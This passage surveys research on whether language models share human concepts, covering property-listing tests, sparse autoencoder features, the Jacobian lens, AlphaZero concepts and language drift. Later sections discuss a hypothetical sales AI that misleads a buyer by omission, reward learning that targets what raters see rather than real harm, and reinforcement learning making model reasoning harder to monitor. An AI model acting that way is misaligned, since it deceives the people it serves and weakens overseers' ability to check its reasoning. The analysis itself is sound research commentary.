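The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings and inner states than people did. Larger models were no better at listing properties, and models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people. The scores hardly changed when the researchers sorted some of the properties by hand, so the model that did the sorting did not cause the differences between models and people.

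The human ceiling of 0.97 exaggerates the gap, though, because it estimates how well the averages of two groups of people would agree, and averaging hides how much individuals differ. Ten lists from one model are more like ten lists from one person, who probably wouldn't reach 0.97 either. Asking individual people for ten lists each would give a fairer ceiling. But individual quirks can't explain why 21 models all differ from people in the same direction.

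Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to training on text. Most current models are also trained further as assistants, which may encourage answers that sound like a thesaurus. Comparing models before and after this assistant training would show how much of the gap it causes.

The rating task suggests that the models have at least some of the information. When the researchers named a property and asked how strongly a noun relates to it, the best model came within about 0.13 of the human ceiling, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

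They also looked for this information inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They first collected features that became active just before the model produced a particular kind of word, such as social words. They then gave the model nouns, asked it to list each noun's properties, and correlated each feature's activity with people's ratings of the nouns. For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. For some scales, including sensory ones, the best feature matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did.

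Picking the best of many features makes such correlations look higher than they would be on new words. The features also responded to some words outside their supposed topic. Artificially turning up a feature while the model listed properties gives better evidence. Turning up the social feature increased the share of social properties by 14.7%, and turning up the feature for inner states increased the share of inner-state properties by 9.4%. The features therefore affect what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the model uses them as a person would.

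### Model ratings and listeners' brains

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) tested whether models' ratings can help explain how one person understands another. A Mandarin speaker told eight stories while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brain. Twenty-two listeners later heard the stories in the same kind of scanner. Twenty other people and five models rated 766 words from the stories on ten scales, including movement, time, emotion and whether the word concerns living things.

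The researchers used the ratings to identify the part of the speaker's brain activity that corresponded to each scale, then used it to predict the listeners' brain activity. Predictions based on the models' ratings were as accurate as those based on people's, and much more accurate than those based on random ratings. The models' ratings were also as good as people's for predicting how well each listener had understood the stories.

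But across the ten scales, people and models differed most on living things, emotion and social matters. Models that the researchers ranked as more capable were closer to people overall, but no closer on emotion. *The Grounding Gap* similarly found that models mentioned feelings too rarely.

The differences don't necessarily mean the models were wrong. For emotion, every model's ratings explained some of the listeners' activity that the human ratings didn't. The people and the models rated each word by itself, outside the story, and the average of 20 people's ratings may leave out something that a model has learned from many more contexts. The study used only one speaker, so we don't know whether the same scales would stand out with another storyteller.

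### Does training on images help?

If models miss sensory properties because they learn only from text, also training them on images should help most with visual properties. Xu, Peng and colleagues found this, according to *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025). The two models trained on text and images matched people's vision-related ratings more closely, particularly for how concrete a word is and how easily it brings an image to mind. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report some improvement for touch, perhaps because people can partly tell how a thing feels from how it looks.

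But these models differ in more than their access to images. On the counts in the table, Gemini did no better than the text-only GPT-3.5. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the earlier GPT models by 0.15 for colours and by about the same amount, 0.16, for pitch and taste, which it could not learn from images. They think better training on text is the more likely cause. Similarly, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models matched people more closely, but GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o, which can also handle sound.

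A better comparison would use two models of the same size, trained on the same text, only one of which also gets images. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the two models don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the task, and that if they do, new data from people can show which is the better model of the human mind.

Images seem to help least with abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues in which visual training brought models closer to people on concrete words but hardly at all on abstract ones. The leading models in *The Grounding Gap* can also process images, but they still listed too few feelings. This makes sense, since a photograph of a courtroom shows little of what it feels like to be treated unjustly.

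### Why the tests disagree

The tests give different answers partly because they measure different things. Suppose a child says yes when asked whether trucks carry heavy loads, but says only that they are loud when asked to describe them, and sorts toy vehicles by colour. The child knows that trucks carry heavy loads but doesn't mention it or use it to group vehicles.

Rating tests, like the question about heavy loads, name the property, so a model only has to work out what people would say about it. Xu, Peng and colleagues even asked how exciting "human beings think" a word is. Success shows that the information is available to the model, but not that the model uses it when nobody asks. Similarly, blind people can know that strawberries are red without using colour to sort fruit.

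Similar ratings can also come from different processes. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sound. The best models' ratings correlated at almost 0.9 with people's. But when a picture came before the sentence, the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly did.

Free listing shows what a word brings to mind without hints, but it also depends on what the speaker thinks is worth saying. A person who lists "judge" and "law" for "justice" may still have strong feelings about justice. So low scores on this test are better evidence about how models talk than about what their concepts are.

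Similarity tests are the most direct way to check whether models acquire human meanings from text (the inheritance claim), because they measure which things a model treats as alike without telling it which property to compare. In the odd-one-out test, which also has a human ceiling, a model trained only on text did clearly better than guessing but clearly worse than people. This supports a partial version of the inheritance claim for everyday objects. Extending the result to words like "justice" would require further tests, because this one used objects that people can photograph.

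Even a perfect score would not convince some sceptics that a model understands words. *Language writ large* argues that models lack the sensory and bodily connection that lets people link a word to the thing it names, and that regularities in human language explain much of their apparent understanding. On this view, a model could relate trucks, cars and bicycles to one another exactly as people do and still be unable to pick out a truck in the street. The objection is strong against a model whose only input is text, but weaker against one that can find a truck in a photograph, even though that model still has no bodily experience of trucks.

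## Do the features inside a language model correspond to human words?

A language model could use "truck" correctly and still group vehicles differently from its users. Researchers can read every number the model computes, but the numbers aren't labeled with their meanings, and a single number often changes in response to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of numbers, like the combination of two that represented "carries cargo" in the toy network.

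### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of separate network that Chlapanis and colleagues used on the Gemma models, rebuilds an activation *h* from a few of its *n* features:

*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature. Each *z* is a weight, either zero or positive, that measures how active the feature is, and *b* is a fixed starting point. The autoencoder calculates the weights from *h*. Training adjusts both the directions and the way it calculates the weights, in order to minimize

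‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first part is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second part penalizes the weights, and a larger α makes the penalty stronger.

The toy network represented a truck as (2, 3). Suppose the autoencoder has three directions, "vehicle" (1, 0), "tall" (0, 1) and "carries cargo" (0.6, 0.8), and *b* is zero. It can rebuild the truck perfectly with a weight of 2 on "vehicle" and 3 on "tall". If α is 1, the squared error plus the penalty is 0 + 5 = 5. A weight of 3.6 on "carries cargo" alone gives (2.16, 2.88), and the total is only 0.04 + 3.6 = 3.64. The penalty therefore makes the total lower when the autoencoder describes the truck with one feature, even though the result is slightly less accurate.

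Many newer autoencoders, called TopK autoencoders, have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest weights. One for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 16,384 features and keeps 64 for each activation.

### How features get their names

The directions that training produces have no names. To name a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it and look for what the texts have in common. A language model often writes the description of what they share. To check the description, researchers give it to another model, without the original texts, and ask which of a new set of texts activate the feature.

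Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this method to score descriptions of features in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They tested each description on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. One feature was active on words like "often" and "sometimes", and its description, "adverbs that express frequency", scored 0.94. The description of another feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored about 0.87. Few people need a word for such abbreviations, but recognizing them helps a model predict legal text.

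These scores measure how well a name predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature does. To find that out, researchers turn the feature up and see how the model's answers change. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of the bridge. When they held this feature at ten times its highest normal level and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

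The feature clearly affects what the model writes about the bridge, but such an extreme setting reveals little about what the feature does at ordinary levels. In a milder test on the Gemma models, turning up the features for social words and inner states made the models list more properties of the matching kind.

Naming is also biased, because people and models describe features in existing words and so easily miss or misname a feature that has no word. Suppose a feature responds to anything that blocks a driver's view, such as a truck, a hedge or fog. If most of the texts that activate it happen to mention trucks, the description will probably be "trucks", and it will score well as long as few of the test texts mention hedges or fog. If the describer finds no suitable word, the feature gets a vague description and a low score, and researchers are likely to ignore it. Both mistakes make a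 model's features seem to match human words more closely than they do, which is one reason some researchers want to coin new words for what models represent.

A feature's description can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 whose connections were still random. Many of the features had descriptions with high scores, probably because a random network's activations depend on which words it receives, so a feature can still track a word.

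### Do the same features come back?

If an autoencoder finds the features a model really uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find them too. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order, but with different random starting values. They matched each feature in the first autoencoder with one in the second so that the matched features were as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one direction that the autoencoder uses to calculate the feature's weight and another that it uses to rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if each of these directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction of its match.

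Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoders in Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a larger autoencoder. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. The feature for frequency adverbs had a match with a similarity of 0.97 and nearly the same description. The Supreme Court feature had a good description too, but its closest match had a similarity of only 0.10, so a single autoencoder can miss features that make sense.

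Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other autoencoders contained a close match. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders. About 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

When the researchers then removed stable features, both the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's next-word predictions became much worse. Removing unstable features had little effect on either, even though the researchers removed four times as many because those were active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Their descriptions mentioned a "substring", or fragment of a word, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings, so they are better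 candidates for matching human words.

### Does the instability belong to the tool or the model?

The language model stayed the same in both studies, so the differences between runs must come from the autoencoders. The type of autoencoder also matters a lot. The table compares three types that use about the same number of features per activation on GPT-2.

| Type of autoencoder | Variation in activations captured | Stable features | Unstable features |
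|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the weights | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Separate learned threshold for each feature | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number of largest weights (TopK) | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of autoencoder is also the least accurate, so stability alone is no reason to prefer its features. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in TopK autoencoders, but only to about 8%.

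The model still influences which features are unstable. Suppose a model represents hues as points around a circle. One autoencoder might describe the circle with directions for red, green and blue, and another might describe it equally well with yellow, cyan and magenta. The closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature would count as shared.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but each run's unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space. The researchers also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders almost always recovered the other 80, but the features they found in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a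 real model has this cause.

Most of the stable features disappeared in the random copy of GPT-2, so stability depends on structure that the model has learned. Much of the instability arises because an autoencoder has to pick separate directions even where nothing in the model favors one choice over another.

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, cites both studies when concluding that much of the conceptual structure found in language models seems to be "an emergent property of individual models". The studies don't support this, because they retrained only the autoencoder, not the language model. To test whether concepts differ between models, researchers would have to retrain the language model or compare different ones.

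In *Towards Universality* (2025), Junxuan Wang and colleagues identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. This suggests that some features don't depend on a model's architecture. But models trained on similar text may share features for the quirks of that text as well as for human concepts.

### Starting from the words

Researchers can start with a word and look for the direction that makes a model ready to output it, instead of finding features and then naming them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which they applied mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

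A language model keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text, and each layer updates that list. The final list determines a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to the list at an earlier layer would change the final lists at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the model scores "truck" by adding the first final number to twice the second. On average, raising the first early number by 1 raises the final numbers by 0.5 and 1, which raises the score by 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. Raising the second early number by 1 raises the final numbers by 2 and 0, which raises the score by 2 + 2 × 0 = 2. The direction for "truck" is then (2.5, 2). Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to produce "truck", either immediately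 or later in the text. Because the effects are averaged over many texts, a change that leads to "truck" in only one odd text barely affects the direction.

An activation usually has strong weights on only about 25 of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of them. The J-space is much like what a sparse autoencoder produces, except that the model's vocabulary fixes the directions in advance.

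### What happens when researchers swap concepts

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6.

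Across 50 questions that required an unstated step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. The swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction contained a bit of "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the spider and then used it to work out the answer.

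If a direction carries the meaning of a word, swapping it for another word's direction should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 tests. Swaps worked less well for months and rarely for animals, and none of the 48 tests with number words succeeded. Most failures occurred where the original word's direction was weak before the swap. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

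The researchers also asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" became active along with the Chinese answer. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This could mean that the two languages share a concept, or that the model answers Chinese questions partly through English.

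If the model does work partly through English, Chinese words could inherit the boundaries of English ones. But this is a single example, and its words translate easily. GPT-4's separate use of the two Russian words for blue shows that at least one model can keep distinctions that English doesn't make with everyday words.

Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models, so independent tests would be valuable. They have released code for applying the method to open models. Two outside neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper changed before publication, partly in response to their questions.

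### What the model uses without putting it into words

The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To test what the rest can do on its own, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed a question or instruction about the passage.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
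|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, after the researchers had added a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for seven other passages. The model therefore represents the language in at least two ways. It uses one to answer questions about the language and another to write in it. Only the first depends on the direction for the word "Spanish".

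The two kinds of representation can also differ without a swap. When the researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, the direction for "python" became more active. A separate measure of whether the code really was Python, which excluded the J-space, hardly changed. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, a measure of tense was strongly active, but the direction for "past" stayed weak. Similarly, people can use the past tense correctly without thinking of the word "past".

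In another test, the researchers recorded the model's activation as it prepared to answer "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for other concepts. The J-space contained only 6% to 7% of the variation in what remained. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest did so 5% of the time. So even if a word's direction closely matches its human meaning, most of what the model represents about the concept could be organized differently.

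The Jacobian lens is more biased toward concepts with names than sparse autoencoders are, because it can only find directions for tokens in the vocabulary. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" because the model splits the word into two tokens. An extended version with about 12,700 whole words fixes this, but it still starts from words people already have. Gurnee and colleagues also sometimes got lists of words they couldn't make sense of, and they don't know whether these were noise or signs of a concept without a name.

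### What would count as the same meaning?

Shani argues that researchers need criteria to separate a concept a model really represents from a feature that merely goes along with it. For a feature to have the same meaning as the word "truck", it should pass three tests:

1. What activates it: the feature should respond to trucks in descriptions, in pictures if the model can process them, and in other languages. It should not respond to the word in "I'll have no truck with him".
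2. What it causes: replacing it with the feature for a car should change the model's answers about carrying gravel or fitting under a low bridge, but not about whether the thing has wheels.
3. How it extends to new cases: the feature should respond to unfamiliar vehicles, such as a driverless flatbed with no cab, roughly as often as people would call them trucks.

The third test is necessary because a feature for large vehicles could mostly pass the first two. It would respond to most trucks and lead the model to predict trouble at low bridges, but it would also respond to a bus and miss a small pickup. Like Locke's child with "gold", a model with this feature might make no obvious mistake until an unusual case came up. The human ceiling applies here too, because people disagree about unusual cases.

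The evidence for the first two tests is uneven. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on the first, and "France" on the second. Finding the same feature in different autoencoders can show that it isn't an accident of one training run, but not that people would draw the concept's boundary in the same place.

None of the experiments described here compares a feature's response to borderline cases with people's judgments. In the closest one, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activation settled close to that for one country or the other. This resembles the way people put a borderline vehicle into one category, although people never have to classify a blend of two countries.

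For the third test, researchers could have a large group of people judge hundreds of unusual vehicles, give a model descriptions of the same vehicles, and compare the feature's activity with the share of people who said "truck". If a single feature failed the test, the model might still represent the human meaning across several features. The researchers would then need to test those features together on new vehicles, so that a combination that fit the first set by chance wouldn't be mistaken for a match.

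## When would an AI mean something different by a human word?

People use ordinary words to tell AI systems what to do. A company may instruct an assistant to be "honest" and avoid "harm", and the instruction works only if the assistant applies these words to new cases as the people who wrote it would.

Suppose a dealer uses an AI system to sell second-hand trucks and tells it to be honest. The system learned in training to count an answer as honest if every sentence in it is true. When a buyer asks about a truck's condition, it praises the new tyres and doesn't mention that the truck once rolled over. The dealer would call that dishonest, but could not have noticed that the system meant something different by "honest" while it was selling trucks that had never crashed.

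Current language models would probably get this case right. Mistakes are more likely in situations that people have rarely written about.

### Why shared values require shared concepts

Researchers working on "value alignment" try to give AI systems human values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems have to share concepts first. For example, young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about whether they have done so.

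Rane and colleagues also mention a 2016 image classifier that labeled pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background. The researchers who built it deliberately trained it on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. Such a classifier looks accurate until it has to label a wolf on grass or a husky in snow. In a more serious case, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Rane and colleagues attribute the death to the software having no concept of people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

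Both systems learned a narrow task, whereas a language model's training data contains the word "wolf" in a huge variety of contexts. The examples show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it happens in current models.

The argument also doesn't require concepts to match completely. The adult and the child can settle their dispute by pouring the juice into two identical glasses. Similarly, an AI system that asks about unclear cases doesn't need as close a match. Rane and colleagues want systems to adjust their concepts in conversation, as people do. But asking helps only if the system recognizes that a case is unclear, and the truck seller had no reason to ask.

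Developers often train models on people's rankings of the models' answers. Rane and colleagues point out that we don't know whether this training gives a model more human-like concepts or only changes its behaviour.

### Would learning a language be enough?

In the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo considers whether an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities, would think in human terms. Learning a language might simply mean learning the concepts it specifies, in which case any system that had learned English would have the concepts of English speakers. Del Rivo thinks this is partly right.

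If "successfully" learning English means using every word as English speakers would in every possible case, the conclusion is true almost by definition, but we can't tell whether any system has done it. We can tell whether a system writes fluent English, but if that is all "successfully" means, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the truck seller was fluent.

Del Rivo gives three reasons why an AI's concepts might differ from ours:

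1. Reality permits many divisions, and which one a mind uses depends partly on its needs and how it is built.
2. Other concepts may be more useful for what the AI is trying to do.
3. The truth about the world may not resemble human categories, so an AI that understands the world better would move away from them.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the first reason is weak, because the world would lead different minds to similar concepts. The third would still apply, since those concepts might not be the ones humans use. The second depends partly on how much computation a concept requires. Calculating a cannonball's path takes far more computation with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics, so a cruder concept can be the better choice. But an advanced concept can also save work, as when a mathematician recognizes a new problem as a case of one that is already solved.

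### Dogs, planets, pawns and harm

Del Rivo expects AI and human concepts of everyday objects to differ little. A weak image classifier may recognize dogs by a confused mixture of cues, and a better one may use the features people use. An even better one might keep using those features, because they may already be the best way to predict which animals are dogs.

This is a good argument against alien concepts, but it applies only to a system that already picks out the right things. It also assumes that the system's task is to predict what people call a dog. A system that predicts damage to bridges would do better with the weight on each axle than with the concept of a truck, but it could still know which vehicles people call trucks. It would get the instruction "keep trucks off the bridge" wrong only if it acted on axle weight instead and let an empty truck across.

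An AI's scientific concepts are much more likely to diverge from ours than its everyday ones. People have replaced their concepts of matter and motion since ancient Greece, but their concept of a dog has hardly changed. Rane and colleagues note that "atom" comes from a Greek word for something indivisible and "planet" from one for a wanderer. People kept both words when they replaced the concepts, and an AI with better physics might likewise keep our words but mean something different by them.

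An AI can still follow an instruction if its theory of the things involved differs from ours, though. On Putnam's account of words like "elm", an ancient Greek who pointed out a planet was talking about the same object as a modern astronomer, even though their theories of planets differed. Likewise, a system can obey an order not to release a poisonous gas whatever its theory of gases is. People would have more trouble understanding its reasons. Del Rivo compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to someone in the year 500.

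People also invent concepts for particular purposes, such as a pawn in chess. The rules of chess make a piece of wood a pawn, and nobody would need the concept without the game. Minds with different purposes therefore have little reason to share such concepts, and Del Rivo expects an advanced AI to create many for activities people have never thought about.

An AI may still form some of the same concepts as people when it has the same purpose. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games or being trained to play like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the activations of AlphaZero's network.

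Del Rivo doesn't discuss moral words, but the same reasons apply to them. The first reason is especially strong for "harm", because people disagree about whether it includes giving offence, causing someone to lose a job or taking a risk that turns out well. A system could learn a meaning that many people use and still not learn the one the writers of its instructions had in mind.

An AI might also learn a different concept if training rewards answers that human raters approve of, because "what raters would call harmful" then predicts the reward better than "harmful" does. The two concepts differ only where raters can't see the harm, which is where people most need the system to get it right.

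The third reason matters for moral words only if there are moral facts that don't depend on what people think. If there are, an AI might understand harm better than its instructors, and they would have to decide whether they want it to act on that understanding.

A model trained to predict human text should also learn what people call harmful. But a system can learn that, just as the bridge system can learn what people call a truck, and still use a different concept to decide what to do.

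A system could also lose a concept it once had. Del Rivo imagines an AI that adopts a new theory and comes to believe that human beings don't exist, only something the theory describes differently. An instruction to protect human beings might then no longer affect what the AI does. Del Rivo doesn't know how much of a problem this would be in practice.

### Chess concepts that have no name

Unlike a model that only predicts human text, a program that plays a game for a score benefits from any distinction that helps it win, even one nobody has named, so it can learn concepts that people have no word for.

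In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts AlphaZero had learned that people might not know, and tried to teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and searched for directions that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one sequence of moves to another.

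Suppose the network describes each position with two numbers. The positions in its preferred sequence are (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the positions in a worse sequence are (1, 2) and (1, 1). Along the direction (1, 0), the preferred sequence scores 2 and then 3, while the worse one scores 1 both times. This direction is a candidate concept because the preferred sequence scores higher at every step. The real method compared the preferred sequence with several worse ones and favoured directions that used few of the network's numbers.

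The researchers then removed candidates that couldn't be taught. For each one, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on other positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

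Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn near the enemy king into advancing, and then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's ended up. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Chess players usually value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, but the advanced pawn had left the king exposed. AlphaZero had combined familiar ideas in a new way.

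The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts and worse on 2. If studying had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The sizes of the gains make the evidence somewhat stronger. But nobody studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for moves that seem unnatural. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less likely to do this.

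The researchers also had trouble saying what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. People may be able to learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can put it into words, but without a description it is hard to check whether they have learned that concept or a different one that recommends the same moves.

### What reinforcement learning does to a model's words

Many language models now also train by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a maths or programming problem and reward it for a correct final answer. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, but the reward doesn't depend on how it words that reasoning.

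Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not limit how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that the reasoning of the most capable models may become harder for people to monitor.

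Their definition of drift makes the second result less worrying than it sounds. If people produce a text with probability *p* and the model produces it with probability *q*, the drift is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all possible texts. Suppose people answer a sum correctly 90% of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. A model that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time has drifted by about 0.2 bits. If it gives that answer only once in a million times, the drift is about 1.5 bits. So a model's drift can grow without limit as it makes human mistakes more rarely, even if every word keeps its meaning.

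Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift could be in the answers. They reply that if a model's answers become right while its reasoning still resembles that of people who get the problem wrong, the words in the reasoning must have changed meaning. But the model could also learn to write the sound reasoning that only a few people manage, using words with their ordinary meanings.

To test drift more directly, they trained three small models on school maths problems, either by reinforcement learning or on worked solutions. Other models then read part of each solution, without the problem, and guessed what answer it would reach. For two of the three models, solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning. This was true even when the readers were copies of the same model trained on the same problems, which suggests that each copy drifted in its own way. The third model could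 already solve many of the problems, and reinforcement learning did not make its solutions harder to follow.

In one solution, the model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. That might be a change of meaning or an ordinary mistake by a small model. The reading test doesn't show that words changed their meanings, because a solution can also be harder to follow when it is shorter or gives its result later.

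Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited, Not Invented* that models mostly picked up the word "wait", which they often write before rechecking a step, from training texts that contained worked reasoning. Some researchers had taken the word's spread during reinforcement learning as a sign that models were discovering how to reflect. Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning in which the original model hardly ever used the word. Accuracy typically rose by about 43 percentage points, but "wait" stayed very rare in 17 cases.

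Reinforcement learning can still change how a model uses an inherited word. In one version of OLMo-3, an open model, it raised the use of "wait" from about 5 to 13 times per thousand tokens. The researchers also gave the model partial solutions, some with a deliberate error. After an error, the model wrote "wait" 47% of the time before reinforcement learning and 74% afterwards. It also wrote "wait" more often after correct steps, but that rate rose only from 20% to 25%, so the word became a better sign of an error. In another model, the researchers' own training method removed "wait" entirely.

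These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning routinely produces a new vocabulary, at least in models of this size. Larger models may behave differently. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schoen and colleagues that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms and used them more often as reinforcement learning continued. Also, "wait" is not much like "harm", because a change in when a model says "wait" doesn't alter which things the word applies to.

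### Coining words for people and models to share

If a model has a concept that no human word fits, people could coin a new word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), for machine concepts that people want to understand and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines. They argue that calling something in a model "safety" encourages people to assume that it matches their own idea of safety, while an unfamiliar word reminds them to check.

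One objection is that a long enough description in existing words would make a new word unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a description is too clumsy to use repeatedly or to combine with other words, just as it would be clumsy to explain what a house is every time you mentioned one.

To teach a language model a new word, the researchers add a list of numbers for it, often copied from an unrelated word. They collect requests that contain the new word, each with one answer that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training makes the fitting answers more likely by adjusting only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

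The "length" word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma, an open model from Google, never met the required lengths with the ordinary word, but met them much more often with the new one.

Another new word made Gemma's answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when the researchers asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Using the word greatly increased that chance.

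They also trained a new word to mean "good" by Gemma's own scoring, using answers that Gemma had scored. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not good" answers, the average was 3.2, and Gemma sometimes refused to answer. Gemma had never been trained on the negated form, so the new word worked at least partly like an ordinary one.

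### How to check that both sides mean the same

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain the new words it had learned. It often could, although its training on each word included only answers that fitted the word, not descriptions of it.

One of the words stood for single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. This looked like a mistake, so the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. The word also cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

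Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it makes models give shorter answers but seems unrelated to brevity to people. That label may be too strong, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be short. Asking some people would be an easy way to find out.

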